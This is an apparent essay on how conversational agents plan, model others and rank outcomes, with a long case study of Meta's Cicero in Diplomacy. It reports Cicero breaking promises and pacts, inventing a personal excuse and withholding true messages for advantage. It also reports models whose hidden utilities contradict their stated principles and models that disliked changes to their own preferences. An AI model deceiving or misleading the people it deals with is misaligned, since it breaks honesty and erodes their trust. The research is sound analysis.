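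When the models had to carry out the household tasks themselves, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 95% of them and Gemini 92.5%, far more than any model completed in Juneja and colleagues' tests. The models and tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But an agent that can send messages can also make up for a poor model of its partner by telling her what she may not know. The scheduler could mention the cupboard whether or not it thinks the manager has heard, because if she has, she only spends a few seconds reading the message.

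## Simulating futures and ranking them by utility

Asking the ward manager about the stock is useful because of what the scheduler can do with the answer. The question itself doesn't save a trip or fill a shelf, so a scheduler that scored actions only by their immediate results would never ask. To compare asking with delivering, the scheduler has to simulate the exchange a few steps ahead.

### The planning loop

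An agent that plans by simulation proposes possible actions, predicts with its world model what each would lead to, and scores the predicted outcomes with its utility function. It then takes the action with the highest expected score, observes what happens, updates its credences, and repeats the process.

Suppose the scheduler can fix Wednesday, fix Thursday or ask the manager first. At its original credence of 0.6 that the stock will last, fixing Wednesday has an expected utility of 0 and fixing Thursday has one of −14. To score asking, the scheduler predicts each possible answer and works out what it would do next. The manager says "enough" with probability 0.9 if the stock will last and 0.2 if it won't.

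| Her answer | Probability | Credence afterwards | Better day | Value of that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Enough" | 0.62 | 0.87 | Thursday | 2.26 |
| "Not enough" | 0.38 | 0.16 | Wednesday | 0 |

value of asking = 0.62 × 2.26 + 0.38 × 0 = 1.4

The scheduler chooses the day but not her answer, so the calculation takes the better of the two days for each answer and then averages over the answers. Without her answer, the highest expected utility it can get is 0, so it should ask whenever the act of asking lowers utility by less than 1.4.

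The value of an answer depends on whom the agent asks. The anxious manager's answer is worth 2.0, but the less careful manager's is worth nothing because neither answer she could give would lead the agent to move the van. An answer from somebody who was never wrong would be worth 6, the maximum for this question.

A scheduler that evaluates one question at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. If the less careful manager and a nurse who has counted the shelves herself are equally reliable, asking either of them alone is worth 0, so the scheduler will ask neither. But a plan to ask both is worth about 3.1, because Thursday becomes the better day if both say "enough".

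Planners represent such possibilities as a tree, with a branch for each action and each result. The tree soon becomes too large to examine in full. With three actions at each step and two possible results for each action, there are 36 futures after two steps and about 60 million after ten. Tree-search programs therefore simulate only some of the branches, mostly those that have looked promising so far, and estimate the value of the situation where each simulation stops.

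An agent can learn its world model instead of getting it from a programmer. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned one by playing board games and Atari video games, and used it to search a tree of possible futures. Its model predicts the rewards, the likely final result and the promising moves, but doesn't try to reproduce the board or the screen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise argues that world models need to capture only the properties that matter for their purpose. In a conversation, though, the other person helps decide what matters. A scheduler that models only stock and vans can plan deliveries well, but it can't answer a manager who asks how a Thursday delivery would affect the inspectors.

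DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2023, instead practises during training on futures imagined by its learned model, then acts without searching. Such an agent may choose Wednesday without first comparing it with Thursday. It could later use its world model to estimate what Thursday would have brought, but it would not have used that comparison to decide.

Errors in the model accumulate over the steps of a prediction. If each step is right with probability 0.95, ten steps in a row are all right only about 60% of the time. An agent therefore has good reason to plan again after every observation. Search also tends to favour plans whose value the model overestimates, since those plans look best.

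### What an utterance does to the plan

If a piece of information takes no resources to get and getting it changes nothing else, its expected value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore it. But an utterance can do harm, because people react to it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the manager takes the scheduler's question to mean that Thursday is settled, and sends home the porter who was to unload on Wednesday. If that causes a loss of 20, the question's expected loss is 2, more than her answer is worth.

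Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee build such reactions into their definition. The expected utility of a message M is

U(M) = U(best action after sending M) − U(best action without M)

The speaker predicts how the message would change the hearer's view of the decision, what the hearer would then do, and what the speaker's best response would be. A true remark about the temperature of a distant star scores zero because it changes nobody's decision.

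In the example of two robots surveying an area, telling the partner about a hidden observation point is worth 3 if the message is certain to get through. If it gets through with probability p, it is worth 3.6p − 0.6. Below a probability of one sixth it is worth nothing, because the first robot would do better to go to the point itself. Announcing "I will observe from that point" is worth only 1, since the partner learns what to avoid but not where to go. In another scenario, the partner can see both points but may mistake the camouflaged first robot for a bush. Announcing a plan is then worth 2, and saying "I am not a bush" is worth 0.5.

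Some messages score below zero even between partners who share an aim. In a simulated air defence with two missiles approaching, one battery's announcement that it will shoot at the missile with the smaller warhead scores −1.26. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also asked 32 graduate students to pick the best of six options in such scenarios. In three of the scenarios, 75%, 69% and 84% of the students chose the message the method ranked highest. This supports the method for partners who share an aim and choose from a short list, which is an easier case than a manager and a scheduler who disagree.

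The method has trouble explaining why anyone should answer a question. The speaker considers only its own utility, so another agent's wish to know something doesn't by itself give it a reason to answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee therefore treat a question as a declaration of ignorance. Suppose the first robot is 99% sure that its partner can see the better point. Telling the partner about the point would gain only 0.04, and sending a message reduces utility by 0.1, so the robot stays silent. If the partner then reports that a tree blocks its view, the first robot's expected utility drops from 4.96 to 2, and telling the partner about the point gains 2.9 after subtracting the 0.1 for the message. The robot answers because its partner's ignorance lowers its own expected utility.

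A scheduler that ranks simulated futures by utility would answer a manager who asks "Why Wednesday?" if leaving her puzzled might lead her to obstruct the delivery. If she could do nothing about the delivery, her question would not affect the scheduler's utility, so it would not reply. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that agents could follow a convention of answering questions or consider their future dealings with each other. Either can produce answers, but considering future dealings does so only while the relationship has value to the agent.

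### Why capable agents must have learned a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. Their proof limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it.

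The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions. It receives a goal, such as reaching the ward and then returning to the depot, and chooses its actions without randomising. A goal can offer alternatives, and its depth is the largest number of sub-goals in any of them. The agent may be imperfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

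Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out P with an error no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose a van that takes the bridge road arrives on time with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to learn this probability from the agent's behaviour alone. She offers the agent two ways to succeed over ten trips: either at most r are on time, or more than r are. The agent's first action shows which goal it is aiming for.

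When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent aims for that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so it switches to that. The switch at seven trips out of ten reveals the 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, because any other point would lower its chance of success too far. The range narrows as the number of trips increases.

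With P at 0.7, a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 must still encode the probability to within about 0.02. The bound is useless for agents that fail some goals completely, as real agents may. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error as long as the agents did well on average.

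Agents that care only about the next step don't need to know the exact probabilities of outcomes. To make an immediate result as likely as possible, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce it, and the same action can be the best one under different probabilities. The paper proves that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. A ward may run out of dressings only one night in a hundred. For a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.016, which is larger than that probability, so the agent could treat running out as impossible.

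*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. It can also succeed by moving at random after its first choice, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if delays counted against the agent.

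The theorem makes it plausible, but does not prove, that an agent that reaches many different goals by talking contains a model of the people it talks to. This would follow if the theorem applied to conversation, with utterances among the agent's actions and other people's reactions among the states. But conversation breaks two assumptions that Cifuentes keeps. The manager may never trust the scheduler again after one lie, so it cannot get back to every earlier state, and she may react differently to the same words next month.

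The theorem also doesn't show that the agent can use its model. Richens and colleagues stress that the information is in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and that this doesn't establish that the agent uses that information to plan. An investigator could learn from the scheduler's choices how often the bridge road is clear, even if the scheduler had no way to tell the manager.

### What coherent preferences require

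The loop also needs a utility function. Nobody writes one into a language model, but researchers can look for one in the model's choices. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. If preferences have both properties and there are finitely many outcomes, we can assign each outcome a number so that whenever the agent prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome has the higher number.

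These numbers only rank the outcomes, with a saved trip above an ordinary Wednesday and a shortage below both. The scheduler also needs to know that a shortage is five times as bad as a saved trip is good. For this, its preferences between gambles must be consistent too, so that the utility of a gamble equals the expected utility of its outcomes.

Fitting probabilities and utilities to an agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the agent uses them. Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility given some beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

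Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ:

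P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the difference between the averages, relative to the spread, into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, it picks the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

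Some of the fitted values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, though it may deny this if asked directly. Exchanging reasons with such a model would be misleading, because its stated principle would not match its choices.

### Preferences that shift

Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over the two orders of presentation, so a model that always picks the first option averages 50% and looks indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead holds that a model whose choice flips when the options change places is responding to the surface of the question and has expressed no preference at all.

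A model's choices can be unstable in this way even when its priorities are steady. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models decided which of two patients should receive a transplant. Changes to the prompt altered which patient they chose, but reordering the cases or swapping the patients' descriptions did not clearly change how much weight they gave to attributes such as age. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of the cases.

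*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. If a model has a single ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Seven open models violated this condition more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order stayed the same. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

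Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and draws on one of them for each answer. Suppose the scheduler switched at random between these three:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' safety | Wednesday | Thursday | Half on each day |
| Cost | Thursday | Half on each day | Wednesday |
| Staff convenience | Half on each day | Wednesday | Thursday |

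The scheduler would prefer Wednesday to Thursday, Thursday to a split delivery, and a split delivery to Wednesday, each two times in three. It would give the manager a sensible reason each time, but the manager still couldn't tell which option it prefers overall.

Mixtures of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 required the equivalent of almost five. But it also took several rankings to explain some models' answers about which of two cities had more people. Population is a matter of fact, so several rankings may reflect different ways of guessing as well as competing values. The tested models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent.

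A coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing the promised outcome.

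Entries written for outcomes the model ranked high won 51.2% of comparisons with entries written for outcomes it ranked low, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since a direct appeal for effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes also had some effect, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which no cause was named.

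This is good evidence that preferences between described outcomes need not work as incentives. It doesn't settle whether those preferences guide choices between plans, which is what a utility function does in the planning loop. A scheduler, for example, has to use its preferences to pick the right day, even if it doesn't try harder for outcomes it prefers.

### Planning and predicting consequences

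The best recent models search well when the consequences are known, as they did in the calendar task of Yin and colleagues. Each change in that task had a stated penalty, so the models didn't have to predict how anyone would react.

Mazeika and colleagues tested something closer to prediction, on models from early 2025 or earlier. They described situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome, for instance with a 70% chance of the good one from one starting point and a 20% chance from another. The larger the model, the more it valued each starting point according to its likely outcome. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models relied on their own expectations about what each starting point leads to. In another test, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the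 average utility of the individual candidates winning. These results show that the models' values fit their expectations, but not that the expectations are right.

A designer can score outcomes with a separate utility function instead of relying on a language model's own preferences. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) lists utility functions among the components developers add to language models to make their choices more orderly. The scheduler could use a language model to propose actions and predict the manager's replies, and a small program to score the outcomes, always counting a shortage as −50. Its ranking would then be stable, but the manager could still disagree with the score given to a shortage.

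### Fixed ends or revisable ends

Jiang and colleagues list four conditions that a rational agent must meet: grounding in facts, logical consistency, indifference to irrelevant context and the ability to rank options. An agent that cannot rank its options has no basis for choosing a day or defending its choice. It is less clear that argument should never change the ranking.

Suppose the manager has said "enough", so that Thursday is worth 2.3, and then argues that the scheduler should count a shortage as −100. If the scheduler agreed, Thursday would be worth −4.2 and it would choose Wednesday, which by its present utilities means giving up 2.3. An agent that judges every change by its current utility function will usually find such a change harmful, however good the argument for it.

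One reply is that −50 was an estimate of how much a shortage harms patients. Her argument then corrects the estimate without changing the deeper aim, much as the robot in an assistance game learns what a person wants. This reply covers many, but not all, disputes that look like disputes about ends. If she objects that the scheduler gives no weight to the porters' night shifts, she is asking for it to consider something new, and a better estimate of the patients' welfare won't answer her objection. On Habermas's view, she is entitled to a justification here too.

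Whether an agent with a fixed utility function misses any reasons depends on whether there can be reasons for an ultimate end. David Hume held that reason only serves the passions. If he was right, the manager can inform the scheduler about means and perhaps change what it cares about, but she cannot show that it cares about the wrong things, so such an agent misses no reasons. If Habermas is right, there can be reasons for ultimate ends, and such an agent can discuss everything except its own.

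Designers have a practical reason to fix some of an agent's ends. If a scheduler can reconsider whether shortages matter, a persistent caller could talk it into causing one. But people can hold commitments they don't expect to give up and still listen to objections and answer them. Taking part in an exchange of reasons therefore seems to require that a good enough argument could change the agent's ends, though some of them can be very hard to change.

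Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence on how language models value changes to their own preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models disliked the reversal of strong preferences more. They add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are also a reason not to assume that a stated dislike would affect what a model does.

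The condition set by Jiang and colleagues applies to the moment of choice, so an agent can satisfy it while changing its ranking over time. If the scheduler starts to count night shifts because the manager has argued that porters matter too, it has changed its ends for a reason that both of them can examine. Language models' preferences shift without such a reason, as when the scheduler's ranking changes because the manager mentioned Thursday before Wednesday.

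## Cicero, a Diplomacy player that combines the four capacities

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an agent that used all four capacities to play the board game Diplomacy with people. Players negotiate in ordinary language and then move pieces on a map. Cicero's designers built largely separate parts for talking, predicting other players and planning, so they could check what it was planning when it sent a message. When a language model talks and plans in a single network, researchers have to infer its plans.

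### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever gets 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, where any promises they make are not binding, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit usually needs support from other units to push out a defender, and those units may belong to another player, so everyone needs allies.

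Programs mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why this method alone does not work for Diplomacy. A program trained this way did badly with people, even when nobody could talk, because it didn't play as human allies expect. Cicero therefore had to stay close to human play while trying to win.

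### From a message to a move

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It suggests ending the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Cicero's next move depends on England's reply.

Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. A network trained on human games estimates each player's orders from the board and the conversation. The researchers call this estimate the anchor, τ. Imitation alone is unreliable, since the network may pick up accidental links between words and moves. A search procedure called piKL therefore assumes that each player also wants to score well. It looks for the policy π (a probability for each possible order) that maximises

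U(π) = expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from the anchor. If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best π gives each order a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the score the player can expect from that order. Suppose people in England's position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking would raise England's expected share of the final score by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the predicted probability of an attack rises from 0.20 to 0.29. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 0.97. A high λ describes a player who does what people usually do, and a low λ describes one who calculates. Cicero doesn't know which kind it is facing, so it uses a range of values.

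Cicero also keeps track of who has heard what. If Cicero and Germany have agreed to attack England, England cannot react to that agreement, so Cicero predicts England's orders from its own conversation with England. This is a limited form of theory of mind. Cicero predicts what the sender of a message will do from what people usually do after such a message and whether the sender would gain by doing something else. It never estimates whether a particular message is a lie.

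Cicero then chooses its own orders. It samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' predicted orders and looks for the orders of its own with the highest expected score against them. If England agrees to the truce, Cicero predicts with probability 0.85 that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts with probability of about 0.9 that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would expose it too much.

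Cicero then decides what to talk about. It picks the order that would help Cicero most among those its partner is reasonably likely to give. This order and Cicero's own planned order make up an "intent". A 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained further on nearly 13 million messages from human games, writes a message to fit the intent. For example, if Cicero is England, it asks France for support when it plans to take Belgium, and offers support when it plans to help France take Belgium.

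To train this model, the researchers needed an intent for every human message. Nobody had recorded these intents, so they used another model to infer them from the conversations, after removing the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but not the intent.

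Finally, Cicero filters its messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in tournament games they rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test it caught about 13 of 20 messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter predicts how each message would change the recipient's orders and rejects messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. This is close to how Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee value a message, and it keeps Cicero from warning a player that Cicero is about to attack them.

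| Capacity | Part of Cicero | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with humans | Language model and filters | Intents contain only moves |
| Planning in response to others | Search, repeated whenever Cicero sends or receives a message | Search plans only the current turn |
| Modelling what others think | Prediction of each player's orders | No explicit check for lies |
| Simulating futures and ranking them | The game's rules and a network that estimates the final score | The network sees the board but not the conversation |

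### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know one of the players was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate in each turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. During the games, nobody wrote a message suggesting they thought they were playing with a machine.

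These results show that the whole system worked, but not how much dialogue contributed. Bakhtin and colleagues provide some evidence that dialogue helped. Cicero's final orders included more effective support between players than the orders it had planned before anyone spoke, although pairs of humans still coordinated better.

Their simulations are harder to interpret. Against six programs that imitated human players, silent agents did poorly. But an agent's score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and removing the intents or the filters didn't lower it. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so almost any friendly chatter led them to act as allies. Sending more messages to copies of Cicero hardly changed an agent's score.

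### How much the talk contributed

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much dialogue helps Cicero by running 180 games between copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three either talked freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more.

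This is good evidence that Cicero didn't need to talk in order to beat copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people. Copies of Cicero all use the same models, so they can probably predict one another well from the board alone. A human ally may need to be told the plan.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games. The copies held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. The average number of supply centres is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and humans with 1.0, though as Italy the two were almost equal.

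Persuasion is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what the listener would have done otherwise. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned orders before they began talking, and took Cicero's from its internal records. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener gave an order that another player had suggested and that was not in the listener's original plan. Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages.

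| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

These figures come from software that reads the messages, and about one in five of the successes it reports is a mistake. The difference between 21.1% and 10.9% is still large. But people knew that a program was playing and became fairly good at identifying it, so some may have ignored its suggestions.

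Jonathan May, one of the researchers, put the conclusion more bluntly in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. This can be true even though the experts found 93% of its messages consistent with its plan, because they compared each message with the plan at that moment, and the plan could be different a minute later.

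### Honest when sent

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, team member Mike Lewis wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, also said, in answers posted by the team's account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero lied only by accident, since it meant its messages when it sent them and later changed its plan.

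Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the published games and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it played Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure kept it out of a game for ten minutes, it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

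A message from Cicero can be honest when sent and still mislead. Suppose Cicero tells England that it will support England's fleet, and plans to do so. Then Germany offers to help attack England. Cicero searches again, as it does after every message, and finds that attacking would score higher. At the end of the turn, it gives the orders from its latest search. England still believes the earlier message, and nothing in the design requires Cicero to correct it.

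What Cicero has said does carry some weight in its choice of orders. It chooses the order with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

so an order loses value if people seldom give it after such a conversation. Suppose that, after Cicero's promise, the anchor makes attacking England ten times less likely than supporting England. The attack then loses 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero will therefore break its promise if doing so raises its expected share of the final score by more than 0.7 percentage points, when the average player's share is about 14%. Even this small penalty reflects how people usually behave, rather than an obligation to England.

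Promises about later turns were based even less on planning. Cicero's search planned only the current turn, and a model that imitated human players generated the rest of the intent. An offer of a lasting alliance could therefore sound like a plan even though the search had not produced one.

The North Sea game is the hardest for the designers to explain, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England. Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero never intended to keep the promise. The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Cicero could in theory have changed its plan between messages, which would make every message honest when sent. The post calls this reading absurd, because an agent whose plans change every few seconds hardly has intentions. It adds that a person who changes plans for a good reason tells those affected as soon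 as possible.

Other explanations are possible too. To reply quickly, Cicero handled each conversation separately, so a message to England might not reflect what Germany had just written. Its filter for contradictory messages also missed some, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans. The transcripts alone can't show which of these happened, but a record of Cicero's intents at each message could. Wongkamjan and colleagues kept such records in their own games.

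The excuse about the girlfriend is a different kind of falsehood. An intent contains only moves, so no intent could have made the excuse true or false. The language model had learned from players who chat about their lives, and the designers had tried to block such inventions with a list of about a hundred words and phrases. The excuse may have helped Cicero pass as human, but it is weak evidence that Cicero planned to deceive anyone.

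Much of the dispute comes from different definitions. The designers count a message as honest if it matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. Cicero can be mostly honest by the first definition and still deceive by the second. An exchange of reasons requires more than sincerity at the moment of speaking, because a promise is also a commitment. A scheduler built like Cicero could sincerely tell the ward manager on Monday that the van will come on Wednesday, then reschedule it on Tuesday without telling her.

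Wongkamjan and colleagues found that humans broke commitments more often than Cicero did, in 1.5% of their messages to other humans compared with 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, although about half of the cases the software flagged were false alarms. Yet people suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and only 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, spotting only five of those that other humans admitted to. If they couldn't tell when Cicero was truthful, being more truthful would hardly have made them trust it more.

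According to Goff, Cicero did better when it didn't lie. He told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, that this was true even when it openly announced an attack, because the victim would then believe its later promises not to attack. He also said that Cicero didn't volunteer information without a purpose but usually answered direct questions honestly. If he is right, honesty and winning mostly went together in these games. When they conflicted, the value filter could withhold a true message simply because sending it would lose Cicero points.

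### General language models as negotiators

Cicero's designers trained its parts on records of more than 125,000 games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones also played adequately. So general training can now give a model what Cicero's designers had to build one part at a time, at least well enough for it to play the game.

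Special training is still useful. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version of Diplomacy without talk. In each test game, the model controlled one power and copies of a rival program controlled the other six. Its average score was 23.0%, compared with an equal share of about 14%. The rival programs included Cicero without the search it normally uses to plan. A model can evidently choose good moves in this game without communicating, so a high score in the full game is poor evidence of skill in negotiation.

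*SPIN-Bench* (2025) deals with this problem by running the same models with and without the negotiation phase. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) instead uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, then compares models with humans and relates the tactics to success in the game. It also cites a 2024 study of 35 negotiation tasks, in which GPT-4 did well overall but had trouble with subjective judgments and with adapting its strategy.

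These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and newer models may negotiate better. But a general model has no separate intent that researchers can read, so it is harder to tell whether it meant to keep a promise when it made one. Researchers can ask the model for its plan before it speaks, though the plan it reports may not determine its move. They can also judge a proposal by what its sender would gain from deceit. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) does this with Cicero's own reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

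### What Cicero could not do

Cicero could argue about the means to a goal. In a test game against one of its designers, it played France and was trying to keep Tunis, which Turkey was demanding. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey replied that these targets were impossible, Cicero described the moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey agreed. The conversation has the form of an exchange of reasons, with a claim, an objection and an answer that addresses the objection.

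But the reasons Cicero gave came from its language model, and its planner had no way to supply them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents were too simple to control whether Cicero asked a question, revealed information or explained an action. They also found that the language model had little ability to explain a complicated set of moves. To catch the worst explanations, they trained a classifier to recognise faulty text after expressions such as "because" and "so that". So when Cicero told Russia why it had attacked, it gave an explanation that a human player might have given, which was not necessarily the actual reason.

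Cicero was even less able to defend a norm. Suppose Russia had objected that a player who agrees not to attack owes the other a warning before ending the agreement. Cicero could have apologised and might have changed its prediction of Russia's next move. But it had no way to consider whether Russia was right, since an unfair attack was bad for Cicero only if it lowered its score.

Nothing said during a game could change Cicero's aim, and the network that estimated the final score did not read the conversations. Cicero also did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so it could not account for the full strategic value of keeping its word.

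Human players also accept the aim of winning when they play, and the rules allow them to deceive one another, so it would be strange to blame Cicero for not questioning the point of the game. Still, a person who is winning can decide to keep a promise to a friend even though she will lose the game as a result, or can be persuaded that she ought to.

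## Giving, challenging and defending reasons

Cicero could make a promise, but it kept no list of what it had promised to whom, and it didn't have to tell the other player when its plan changed. An agent is answerable for what it says if others can challenge its claims and it must respond by giving a reason or taking the claim back. None of the four capacities makes an agent answerable in this way. The scheduler could talk to the ward manager, plan around her replies, model her beliefs and simulate her next move, and still treat "the ward has enough saline" as just a sentence that stops her complaining.

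### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it and licenses others to repeat it. If somebody challenges them, they can refer the challenger to her. Entitlement is the right to make the claim. A speaker has it by default and has to show it only when there is some reason for doubt. Kibble discusses the statement "Yesterday I was at home alone", which most people would accept without proof, but a police officer who had seen the speaker stealing records on a security camera at the time would ask for evidence.

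A scoreboard differs from a model of someone's mind because it records what they are committed to, whether or not they believe it. If the manager says that the ward has 40 bags of saline and uses 15 a day, she is committed to the stock lasting two days, even if she has never done the sum. A liar is as committed to his claims as an honest speaker is. Brandom even wrote, "I do not officially believe in belief", though Kibble notes that Brandom regularly slips back into talking about mental states. Scorekeeping is convenient for machines, because people can keep score on what a machine says without first settling what it believes.

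Suppose that on Tuesday morning the scheduler tells the manager that the ward has enough saline to last until Thursday morning. At 15 bags a day, that takes 30 bags. The table shows the manager's scoreboard for the scheduler as the conversation goes on.

| Move | What the scheduler is committed to | Is it entitled to "enough saline"? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler asserts that the ward has enough saline | Enough saline | Yes, by default |
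| The manager asks how it knows | Enough saline | Only if it can answer |
| The scheduler cites a count of 40 bags | Enough saline, 40 bags in stock | Yes, if she accepts the count |
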